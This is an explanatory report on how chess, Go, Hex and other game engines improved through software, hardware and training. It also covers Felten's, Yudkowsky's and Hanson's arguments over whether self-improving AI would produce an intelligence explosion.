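KataGo's developers kept training networks after one beat ELF with less computing power. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the later networks are stronger than that one and took more than 15,000 days of processor time, about 29 times as much.

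### Why training levels off

A flat training curve may mean that the engine is close to perfect play, that its network is too small, or that something in the training method is limiting it.

In a solved game, perfect play is the easiest cause of a plateau to confirm. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo of a program that never makes a mistake, and Jones's best Hex players were level with MoHex. This ceiling matters for forecasting whether one developer's lead over another will last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) classes performance in games among the measures that grow without limit, so that a developer whose computing power grows faster than a rival's keeps a lasting lead. That describes the rising part of the Hex curve, but near perfect play the lead shrinks to nothing, however much more the richer developer spends.

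When a network's size limits its strength, a larger one trained in the same way plays better. In Hex, small networks levelled off well below perfect play, but the best strength attainable continued to rise with training computing power because larger networks overtook them.

In Oware and checkers, however, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros ruled out perfect play as the reason, because Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Lack of capacity cannot be the reason either, since a large network can represent anything a smaller one can. They first suspected the way the program encoded the Oware board, but in a later paper they pointed to the order in which the networks learned and forgot. In both games, players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many games end in the same few positions, which become unusually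 common in the training data. The largest Oware network improved on opening positions at first, then got worse at them while it continued to improve on endings. The improvement on endings helped little, because even a weak search can solve most of them. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Chess and Go games do not converge on a few final positions.

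KataGo's results suggest that the training method limited ELF too. The KataGo network that beat ELF had the same number of layers and the same width as ELF's, so ELF had not reached the limit for a network of that size. The comparison is imperfect because KataGo's network also had the whole-board connections and Go-specific inputs.

Braun's chess project, published in September 2026, shows how hard it can be to find out why an engine has stopped improving when nobody knows what perfect play looks like. The main run took two and a half days on eight graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent, and produced a network with 6.3 million parameters. Braun then continued training and rated the engine 28 times over 9.2 hours, with 64 searches per move. The average rating rose by 3 Elo, from 2,373.7 for the first 14 ratings to 2,376.7 for the last 14. Tests of three saved versions with 400 searches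 per move showed no sustained gain either.

The engine was far from perfect play, since the same kind of network gained hundreds of points from a deeper search. To test whether the network was too small, Braun trained a larger one, which only matched the smaller one. This is weak evidence against size as the cause, because the larger network trained for a limited time and started as an exact imitation of the smaller one, which may have kept it close to what the smaller one had learned.

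There is some evidence that the method was at fault. When the main run ended, it was using searches of 600 visits. In an earlier test with a fixed network, a search of that size chose the same move as a search of 10,000 visits in only 72% of positions. Deeper searches would therefore have given the network different and probably better moves to imitate, but each game would have taken more computing power.

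Earlier in the project, small choices in the method had seriously harmed training. To save computing, Braun had left the ends of long games out of the training data and searched them less. The network then failed to finish off winning positions, and around 30% of games reached the length limit. More than a third of the training positions were therefore labelled with a rough guess instead of a real result, which made the network worse at finishing games. It recovered after Braun restored the endings and changed several other settings.

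Braun proposes four ways to get past the plateau: a much larger network, deeper searches during self-play, fewer training passes over each position, and a larger store of past games. The last three change only the training method, and Braun has not yet compared any of them using equal amounts of computing power.

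## Modern programs on old hardware: separating software from hardware

Rating histories cannot separate the effects of software and hardware, because nearly every program in them ran on the machines of its own time. A cleaner comparison tests an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind.

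Christiano divided the progress of chess engines among three sources: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how much faster software would improve if research effort rose massively. If much of the past gain came from adapting programs to each new generation of machines, more research without new machines would add less than past progress suggests.

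An invented example shows how the third source complicates the accounts. Suppose the new machine is a thousand times as fast as the old one, and the four cells have these ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 3000 |
| New program | 2700 | 3600 |

Upgrading both the program and the machine adds 1,200 points. The new program alone adds 300, and the new machine alone adds 600. The other 300 points appear only when the new program runs on the new machine. The gain credited to software therefore depends on the order of the upgrades. It is 300 points, a quarter of the total, if the program is upgraded first, and 600 points, or half, if the machine is upgraded first.

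The same thing happens if we measure software by the computing it saves. Assume that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points to the old program and 300 to the new one, which fits the table. With the old machine's computing power as the unit, the programs need:

| Level of play | Old program | New program | Saving from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| 3000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |
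| 3600 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 times |

If the new program were just a faster version of the old one, the saving would be the same in every row. Christiano proposed measuring the top and bottom rows with two matches, one slowing the new engine until it barely beat the old engine on the old engine's original hardware, and the other speeding up the old engine until it matched the new one on modern hardware.

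Researchers have filled all four cells for a different problem. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each had 15 minutes per problem. The best solver in each cell solved this many of 200 problems:

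| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 73 | 93 |
| New solvers | 106 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, because the new solvers on the old computer solved slightly more problems than the old solvers on the new one. But new software alone added 33 problems and new hardware alone added 20, while the two together added 122, so more than half the gain required both. The exact split depends on the choice of problems, which came from competitions held after the old solvers were written.

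### Stockfish 8 on slower and slower machines

A year before Christiano's post, Michael Hippke tested a new chess program at old computing speeds in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He wanted to measure hardware overhang, a situation in which computers are already powerful enough for a task but the programs are too inefficient to do it. A better program could then run immediately on many existing machines.

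He chose Stockfish 8, a strong engine with a handcrafted evaluation function, and played about 10,000 games between it, slower copies of itself and older engines. He put Kasparov's rating at 2850, and Stockfish 8 fell to that level when slowed to the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer processor from 1994. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

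Hippke repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time publishing the loss from each halving of the computing. He took Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 from CCRL's list as the starting point, and worked downwards by playing each copy against one with half the time:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Loss from this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
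| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings of computing power lowered the engine's rating by a total of 97 points, and the last four lowered it by 899. An engine that searches millions of positions per move can therefore lose most of its computing power and remain very strong.

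The individual steps are less reliable. The first matches had only 100 games each. Even if four fifths of the games were draws, each match's margin of error would be about 30 points, so the loss of 14 could be due to chance. Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the second half of the series, so the margins there are too small to explain why the losses go from 175 to 86 and then to 277. Timing may be the cause, because the slower copy had only about half a millisecond per move by the last match, and small delays in the computer could have affected the results.

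Matching these speeds to calendar years adds a larger uncertainty. In the 2020 version, Hippke converted Stockfish's speed into a general measure of processor speed. In 2021 he used Stockfish speeds that people had recorded on old processors, and the date when Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. The programs that existed at the time reached that level on home computers only around 2006, so the overhang is still roughly ten years.

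The date also depends on how long the engine has to think. In the table, Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 at about 80,000 positions per move. Hippke lists speeds of 6,200 positions a second for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 1,000 for a 33 MHz 386 from 1989, so the Pentium would need 13 seconds per move and the 386 about 80. Kasparov and Deep Blue had an average of three minutes for each of their first 40 moves. With that much time, the table would put the date no later than 1989. A date of 1997 fits only if the engine moves within a few seconds. The earlier date is not trustworthy either, since CCRL's scale is not firmly tied to human ratings, but generous thinking time clearly did not produce the overhang.

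Self-play probably also made the estimate too conservative. Hippke fixed the rating at the fastest setting and subtracted the rating losses measured in games between copies of the same engine. If self-play exaggerates those losses, Stockfish 8 was stronger at the slow settings than the table implies.

Memory could bias the result the other way. Hippke gave Stockfish one gigabyte, which he admits was almost unheard of on a 486. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish developers' wiki, reports how much strength Stockfish 15.1 lost when it had less memory for storing positions. It lost 48 points in 60-second games when its memory was cut from 64 megabytes to one, and 95 points in games four times as long when its memory was cut from 256 megabytes to one. An engine that examines only 80,000 positions per move has much less to store, about one megabyte at ten bytes each, so a real 486's smaller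 memory would probably have weakened it little.

However, nobody has optimised Stockfish for a 486. Hippke notes that developers test engines mostly in fast games on modern machines, where engines search millions of positions per move, and guesses that adapting Stockfish 8 to old processors would make it a few times as efficient. Christiano's match on old hardware also understates software progress if programmers have stopped working on slow machines.

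A new kind of program can be stronger than its predecessors on modern machines but weaker on old ones. Hippke estimated that Leela, which relies on a large neural network, would play at a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need only half the computing power to reach the same level.

### Old programs on new machines

Running an old program on modern hardware turned out to be harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first looked for a 1997 version of Fritz, but versions before 2001 could not communicate with today's testing software. He instead used Rebel 6, a leading commercial program that its author had adapted to work with it. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 14.

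That result puts the gap at roughly 1,100 points or more, but it cannot show how much the new machine helped Rebel, because Rebel's rating on a 90 MHz Pentium was already 1,129 points below Stockfish 13's on modern hardware. Measuring the new machine's effect would require opponents of intermediate strength, such as the third reference engine that Christiano recommended as a check.

Hippke could separate software gains from hardware gains over a shorter period by comparing Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. At equal speed, the older version needed 32 times as long to match the newer one. Good home processors became about eight times as fast over the same years. Software therefore supplied five doublings and hardware three, or about 62% and 38% of the combined gain.

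Hippke measured the shares in Elo. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as long closed 189 points of the gap. The full gap was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish developers' tests, so he concluded that software explained 50% to 70% of the progress. The CCRL figure fits his results better. If eight times the computing closes 189 points and 32 times closes the whole gap, a gap of 631 would require the last two doublings to add an average of 221 points each, compared with 63 for the first three. All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the shares could differ in longer games.

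Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, that faster computers explained all the progress of the previous ten years. He matched Komodo 8, running on a smartphone, against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, running on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two.

Six games is a small sample, but enough to reject the claim that software contributed nothing. The factor of 50 is less certain, because Albert Silver measured it by running Komodo on both devices, and Shredder, which predated some of the desktop processor's features, may have gained less from the desktop.

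The data for the four cells therefore differ greatly in quality. They are excellent for modern programs on modern machines, where a single test can include tens of thousands of games. The SSDF's lists from the time provide reasonable data for old programs on old machines. For modern programs on old machines, the evidence comes mostly from simulations, in which experimenters shorten the thinking time on a new computer and compare its speed with records from old ones. The data are poorest for 1990s programs on modern machines, and without better data nobody can calculate how much of the progress since then came from adaptation.

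### Releases compared on the same machine

Programs of different ages are much easier to compare on one modern machine. Grace used CCRL's ratings to show that software had continued to improve after 2006. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, and by 2013 Komodo was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1. In the single-processor ratings that Albert Silver quotes, Komodo 8 is 507 points stronger than Shredder 9, which was near the top ten years earlier, around 2004.

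For Stockfish, *Useful data* gives the results of a tournament among nine releases, with five seconds per game plus a twentieth of a second per move. Ratings are relative to Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016:

| Release | Unbalanced openings | Ordinary three-move openings |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Stockfish 8 | 96 | 97 |
| Stockfish 9 | 142 | 147 |
| Stockfish 10 | 200 | 211 |
| Stockfish 11 | 231 | 242 |
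| Stockfish 12 | 406 | 458 |
| Stockfish 13 | 477 | 536 |
| Stockfish 14 | 553 | 611 |
| Stockfish 15 | 628 | 661 |

That is about 100 points a year with no change in hardware. The Stockfish 14 announcement gives a lower figure for part of the same period, at least 400 points over Stockfish 7, or about 80 a year. The tournament's very fast games probably account for much of the difference.

The largest step, from Stockfish 11 to 12, came with NNUE. Before that release, the developers had tested the network by itself against the handcrafted evaluation, giving both versions equal time. It gained 93 Elo points in 60,000 games of ten seconds on one thread and 89 in 40,000 games of twenty seconds on eight threads, each with a margin of about two points. The gains were almost identical, but the network won 2.8 games for each loss in the faster games and 4.8 in the slower ones. Its larger advantage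 in the slower games didn't produce a larger Elo gain because 61% of them were draws, compared with 45% of the faster games.

By the release of Stockfish 12, further work had increased the gain. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers puts the lead over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points. In the five-second tournament, the lead was 174 to 217 points, depending on the openings.

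NNUE's performance also depends on the machine it runs on. In a test described in *Useful data*, the developers switched off the updating of stored sums that makes the network fast, and the engine lost 46% of its speed and about 68 points. The network would lose even more speed on an old processor without instructions for handling many numbers at once. A commenter on Christiano's post therefore recommended Stockfish 11, the last release before NNUE, for tests on old hardware, and added that a 1997 computer would not have had enough memory for the network.

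The level of play affects these comparisons, as it did in the invented example. According to *Useful data*, the sixfold speedup from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 holds for ten-second games, but in 60-second games the older version needs about 16 times as long to match the newer one. (The 16 is an extrapolation, because the developers tested time handicaps only up to eightfold.) Measured in computing power, three years of software development were therefore worth nearly three times as much in the longer games, even though the newer version's Elo lead at equal time on unbalanced openings was about the same in both kinds of game.

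One reason may be that the developers designed the newer version for deeper searches. Another is that extra time adds fewer points in longer games, so an engine needs more of it to make up the same deficit. Christiano's third source therefore includes diminishing returns as well as deliberate adaptation.

### Computing hidden inside the software

Even a comparison on identical machines leaves out the computing used to develop the program. A modern engine contains knowledge that its developers obtained by running other computers for a long time. Christiano asked experimenters to exclude such knowledge, or at least to measure its effect, if producing it took more computing than the old engine's developers had available.

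Endgame tables add little to an engine's strength. They list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left, and computers produce them by working backwards from finished games. Hippke put the value of tables with up to seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes, at about 50 points. *Useful data* reports much lower values for six-piece tables, with gains of 14 to 17 points for Stockfish 6 to 11 and only 3 for Stockfish 15. A 50,000-game test of Stockfish 17.1, quoted by Uski in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, found no measurable gain. The decline began when Stockfish adopted NNUE neural networks, which suggests that the networks evaluate endings well enough to make the tables largely redundant.

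Improving Stockfish takes a lot of computing power, because its developers keep a change only if it does well in a large number of test games, which volunteers' computers play. The first NNUE test needed 60,000 games to reach a margin of error of two rating points, and confirming an improvement of only one point takes even more. By the release of Stockfish 16, the testing system could use tens of thousands of processor cores. Test games also matter for Hippke's experiment, because the developers had tuned Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation in the same way. Stockfish 8 could run on a computer from the mid-1990s, but programmers of the time could not have played all the games needed to tune it.

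The largest share of the hidden computing went into the trained networks. Stockfish 14 learned from billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more from Stockfish itself. By Stockfish 18, the developers could train on more than 100 billion of Leela's evaluations. At the speed Hippke lists for Stockfish 8, a 75 MHz Pentium would take about six months to visit that many positions once, and Leela's network does far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish 8 does. Training Leela beforehand took additional computing.

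Whether to count the computing used to develop a program depends on the question. A hardware overhang concerns what existing machines could do with a better program, so how much computing went into developing it doesn't matter. Predicting what more research would achieve on a fixed stock of computers requires counting that computing as hardware. If it counts as hardware, Stockfish's gains on equal machines since 2020 overstate what better ideas alone would have added.

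## The argument from chess ratings against an intelligence explosion

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess ratings to argue that self-improving AI might never cause an intelligence explosion. Writing on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he was responding to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

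Felten's argument has four steps:

1. The inputs to computer chess grew exponentially. Computing power doubled about every 18 months for decades, and chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate.
2. The output grew linearly. The ratings of the best engines rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, and Elo is the natural measure of skill at chess.
3. Designing machines may be like playing chess, so that exponentially more intelligence in the designer brings only linear improvement in its performance as a designer.
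4. If so, machine intelligence grows barely faster than linearly.

The last step rests on an equation in which the growth of intelligence, I, is proportional to its logarithm:

dI/dt = log I

Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T. Starting from about 2.7, it reaches 500 after 100 units of time and 7,800 after 1,000. Between those two times, its speed of growth rises only from 6.2 to 9.0.

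The equation's early behavior depends on the unit of intelligence because it uses a logarithm. An intelligence of exactly 1 never improves, and anything below 1 gets worse. The choice of unit does not affect the long-run shape of the curve, but it determines whether improvement begins at all, and chess ratings provide no basis for choosing the unit.

Felten offered the third step as a possibility. He called it a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much extra computing improves results, and found it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess. He therefore put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Thorstad similarly argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions without enough support. Felten's argument succeeds as an answer to Good's "unquestionably",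 since one plausible alternative is enough to undermine that certainty, but it is much harder to show that the chess record makes slow growth likely.

Five years earlier, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had described a more pessimistic version of the argument in order to dispute it. In this "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back log(w). It reinvests the return and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the returns are 6.908, then 6.915, and then hardly change, so improvement stops almost at once.

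Felten's equation also has logarithmic returns, but its growth never stops because each gain is added to all the earlier ones. The fizzle adds only the latest return to the original 1,000. If the AI in the fizzle kept its gains too, a thousand rounds would raise 1,000 to about 9,400. An AI would normally keep its earlier improvements, so Felten's version is more reasonable.

### Felten's defence of the Elo scale

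Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied four days later in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He described an alternative scale, ExpElo, which exponentiates each player's Elo rating. Elo predicts a result from the difference between two players' ratings, while ExpElo uses the ratio. Both scales give the same predictions, but linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in ExpElo. Felten acknowledged that this works for any measure, because exponentiating turns linear growth into exponential growth and taking the logarithm reverses it.

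He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes, such as expert and master, that are each 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for classifying players, but a 200-point step only means that the stronger player scores about 3.2 times as many points as the weaker one. It doesn't measure how much more a machine could contribute to research if it were one class better at designing machines.

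One reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that we can only order players from worst to best, so any number attached to that order is arbitrary, as is its rate of growth. Felten answered that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. This was a large concession, because he had based his argument on the example of chess.

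Felten also thought the choice of scale would soon stop mattering, because engines were approaching perfect play. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and each game lasts 50 moves. She makes one mistake every two games on average, so at least half her games contain none. Against a perfect opponent, she would score at least half the points in those games and at worst nothing in the others. That is 25% overall, so a perfect player's rating can be only about 200 points above hers. (The share of games without a mistake is actually 0.99^50, or 61%, which reduces the gap to about 145 points.)

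Felten cited research by Regan that put perfect play at a rating of around 3600. Stockfish was then at about 3400 and AlphaZero perhaps at 3500, so at a gain of 50 points a year he expected ratings to level off within a few years. But ratings kept rising. Leela passed 3600 on the SSDF list in 2023, and Stockfish has continued to gain about 42 points a year by its developers' figures, though neither set of ratings is on Regan's scale. The large share of draws between top engines from ordinary openings is consistent with Felten's broader claim that the best engines were approaching perfect play.

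A limit on how well chess can be played is weak evidence of a similar limit on AI design. Every chess position has a best possible result, and engines are close to achieving it. To apply the same reasoning to AI, one would have to show that existing designs are also close to the best possible one.

### Elo as a power law

The readers' objection can be made exact. If one player is rated d points above another, the ratio of their scores is 10^(d/400). In a game without draws, this ratio is the odds of winning. We can therefore define a player's strength as

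S = 10^(Elo/400),

so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their scores. Fogelson and colleagues call this Bradley-Terry strength and compare it to a lottery. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength, and one random draw decides the game.

Now suppose that an engine's rating rises by b points for every tenfold increase in computing power, C:

Elo = k + b log₁₀(C)

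Substituting this into the definition of strength gives

S = 10^(k/400) × C^(b/400).

A straight line on the Elo scale is thus a power law in strength, and its exponent is the Elo gain per tenfold increase divided by 400. The studies in earlier sections give very different exponents:

| Evidence | Elo per tenfold increase in computing | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo 9.3, last doubling of thinking time | 169 | 0.42 |
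| Connect Four, training | 220 | 0.55 |
| Historical chess programs | 242 | 0.6 |
| Komodo 9.3, first doubling of thinking time | 478 | 1.2 |
| Hex, training | 500 | 1.25 |
| Houdini 3, first doubling of nodes | 1,007 | 2.5 |

When the exponent is 1, doubling the computing power doubles the strength, a gain of 120 Elo points. Strength grows faster than computing power when the exponent is above 1, and more slowly when it is below 1. Komodo 9.3's exponent is above or below 1 depending on how long the engine was thinking before the doubling.

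To see why the line matters, suppose that a machine's ability to improve machines depends on its intelligence in the way that chess strength depends on computing power. Felten's equation then becomes

dI/dt = I^a,

where a is the exponent. If intelligence starts at 1, the solutions are:

- for a below 1, I = (1 + (1 − a)t)^(1/(1 − a)), which grows as a power of time;
- for a equal to 1, I = e^t, which is exponential growth;
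- for a above 1, I = (1 − (a − 1)t)^(−1/(a − 1)), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(a − 1).

| Time | a = 0.6 | a = 1 | a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.9 | 10 | 49 | 2.6 million |
| 4 | 11 | 55 | infinite |
| 10 | 56 | 22,000 | |

With the exponent for historical chess programs, growth keeps slowing in percentage terms, but intelligence still reaches about 3.2 million after 1,000 units of time, compared with 7,800 in Felten's model. With the exponent for Hex, intelligence becomes infinite at time 4.

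The difference between slow growth and an explosion does not even require a different game. In a game without draws, the odds that a player wins two games in a row rather than losing both are the square of the odds for a single game. If we measure strength by these two-game odds, the exponent for historical chess programs doubles from 0.605 to 1.21, and the equation reaches infinity at about time 4.8. The same chess data therefore give three answers:

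| Measure of chess skill | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| Elo | as T log T |
| Odds of winning one game | as T^2.5 |
| Odds of winning two games in a row | infinite at a finite time |

These calculations illustrate the problem of scale and are not forecasts. Chess strength does not measure the ability to design machines, and the units of time are arbitrary. Nothing real becomes infinite, as Felten argued in the previous post of his series. An infinite solution means growth would keep speeding up until it met some limit that the equation leaves out.

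### Choosing a measure

If the same data can support either conclusion, the choice of measure needs a reason. Fogelson and colleagues examined this problem when studying whether developers with little computing power eventually catch up with rivals that have more. They found that the answer depends on whether the measure of performance has an upper limit.

Chess shows how this works. Suppose two developers start level with a fixed opponent. In each period, the richer one's computing power grows a hundredfold and the poorer one's grows tenfold. If every tenfold increase adds 242 points, the results are:

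| Period | Richer developer's Elo lead | Ratio of strengths | Scores against the fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 94% and 80% |
| 2 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 99.6% and 94% |
| 3 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 99.98% and 98.5% |

The richer developer's lead grows steadily when measured in Elo and multiplies when measured in strength, but it nearly vanishes when measured by scores against the fixed opponent. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same happens under any measure with an upper limit. If a measure has no limit and grows regularly, the poorer developer catches up only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. They point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion at chess, so the richer developer's extra computing power is worthless to someone who only wants to beat people.

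Similar pairs of measures exist outside games. A model's accuracy on a test cannot exceed 100%, but the number of nines in its reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues advise choosing the measure that reflects how much an improvement is worth in practice. That is a better criterion than Felten's, which was how long people had used the scale.

In self-improvement, an improvement is worth whatever it adds to the next round of research. This supports Grace's advice to measure output in the same units as input. In her example, a chess program's speed repeatedly doubles. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its Elo rating grows linearly, and its search depth grows only with the logarithm of its speed. If the input is computing power, a better program's output should be measured by the computing power it saves.

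Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 shows how much the choice of unit changes the result. Eight years of software development added roughly 50 to 80 Elo points a year, which looks like linear growth. Over the same period, the computing power needed for a given playing strength fell 32-fold, so software efficiency grew exponentially, by about 54% a year.

Grace's advice also points to a weakness in Felten's equation. The equation takes the logarithm of intelligence, which gives something like an Elo rating for designing machines, and then adds that rating to intelligence as if one point of design skill produced one unit of intelligence. The chess record doesn't support this, because an engine's rating points don't turn into computing power.

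Suppose instead that each point of design skill raised intelligence by a fixed percentage. The equation would be

dI/dt = I log I,

and the logarithm of intelligence would itself grow exponentially. Starting again from 2.7, intelligence would reach 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. Design skill still depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, exactly as Felten assumed. The explosion comes entirely from how the equation converts skill into further intelligence.

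### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read the evidence

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute for which Grace wrote her report, accepted Felten's kind of evidence but thought it was incomplete. Two of the dozen or so facts he listed about returns on intelligence concern chess. One is that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program a linear gain in search depth, and apparently in Elo. The other is that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than hardware, especially once programmers began sharing their source code.

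For the second fact, he compared Deep Blue, rated about 2700 with 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second, with Deep Rybka 3, rated 3202 on a home computer with 2.4 billion. The comparison is unreliable. Deep Blue did most of its searching on special-purpose chess chips, whose work does not consist of such operations. The home computer's 2.4 billion counts clock cycles per second, and its processor can do several operations in each cycle. The two ratings also come from different scales. Still, the later tests on identical machines show that he was right to conclude that software improved greatly.

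Other items on the list are evidence against diminishing returns. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but people achieve far more than four times as much. Intel's research spending and the computing power of its chips both grew exponentially, but computing power grew faster. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases, so nobody should pick one historical curve and apply it to self-improving AI. He proposed modelling causes instead, which for chess would mean describing how programs improve with both computing power and the time engineers spend on the algorithms.

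His main example of such reasoning uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers who themselves run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third. The total approaches 36 months, by which time the speed is infinite. In the notation used above, people working at a constant pace make speed grow in proportion to itself, and researchers who speed up along with their computers multiply that growth by their own speed. The exponent a is therefore 2. (If the researchers benefit from each improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling, the speed becomes infinite after about 26 months.)

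Yudkowsky did not believe these numbers, and by 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to matter much. He used the example to show that a trend produced by researchers of fixed ability should speed up when the researchers improve. The argument assumes that research does not become harder at the same rate. He based that assumption on other evidence, mainly the evolution of the human brain.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, distrusted this kind of model. In posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson argued that new theories are easy to invent and hard to check, and that for distant questions we should rely on ideas that have worked well on familiar ones. He preferred to compare AI with past changes in the rate of growth, such as those brought by farming and industry.

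Hanson still thought growth could be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement of his view, that the world economy might come to double every few months or faster, compared with about every 15 years now. But he doubted that a single project would pull far ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the scenario Hanson criticised, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation and its AI rapidly improves. Hanson thought that innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy, and that AI systems would become similar enough to share their improvements.

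On this point the history of chess engines supports Hanson, since Stockfish's developers borrowed NNUE from shogi and trained their networks on Leela's evaluations. The small gaps between the top engines' ratings are weaker evidence, because draws compress them. Yudkowsky agreed that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared ideas. This and Hanson's argument led him to take more seriously the possibility that many AI systems would advance together, though he still thought it more likely that one would pull ahead.

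### More computing for a program, or a better program

Felten also conflates giving an unchanged engine more computing power with redesigning the engine. An AI that improves AI systems would be redesigning them, so the returns to design matter most.

Felten listed the exponential improvement of chess algorithms as an input, alongside faster hardware. Better algorithms are an input to a chess engine, but they are the output of the programmers' work, and Felten should have counted them as evidence about design. If algorithms improved exponentially while the programmers' own abilities stayed roughly the same, the programmers achieved steady percentage gains. That is unlike an activity in which even exponentially more intelligence yields only linear improvement.

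Redesigning an engine also changes its returns to computing power, so no single exponent describes chess. In Kominek's tests, the largest gain from one doubling of nodes corresponds to an exponent of 0.8 for Stockfish 1.31 and 2.6 for Stockfish 16. Neither an equation with a fixed exponent nor a forecast based on how one engine responds to more time accounts for this change.

Adding more copies of a system is a separate case, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a 1999 internet chess game between Kasparov and a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that groups of people combine their thinking inefficiently, and suggested that AI systems might do better because they could copy skills from each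 other. He later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the result much weaker evidence.

None of this shows that redesign would lead to an explosion. The number of programmers grew and they tested their ideas on ever faster machines, so the exponential gains may have required exponentially growing effort. In that case, an AI would have to become a much better researcher with each round of redesign just to maintain the same rate of progress. Plotting ratings against years or computing power cannot settle this, because neither measures research effort.

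## What Stockfish's development shows about returns to research

Stockfish has an unusually detailed public record of both research effort and results. Its developers measure how much strength each version gains, and the volunteer network that tests their ideas logs every test. Economists' standard equation for comparing research inputs with outputs includes a ratio that determines whether research would speed up or slow down once its results improved the researchers themselves.

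### The law of motion

The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of the Hex study) proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Applied to software, it is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ,

where A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ sets the overall pace. The growth rate is proportional, as in "20% a year".

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, a program that is four times as efficient improves half as fast for the same effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

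The return to research effort is r = λ/β. The law implies that A^β rises at a rate proportional to E^λ. After a long period of constant effort, A^β is therefore roughly proportional to E^λ, and A to E^(λ/β), or E^r. This means a lasting one percent rise in effort eventually raises efficiency by r percent.

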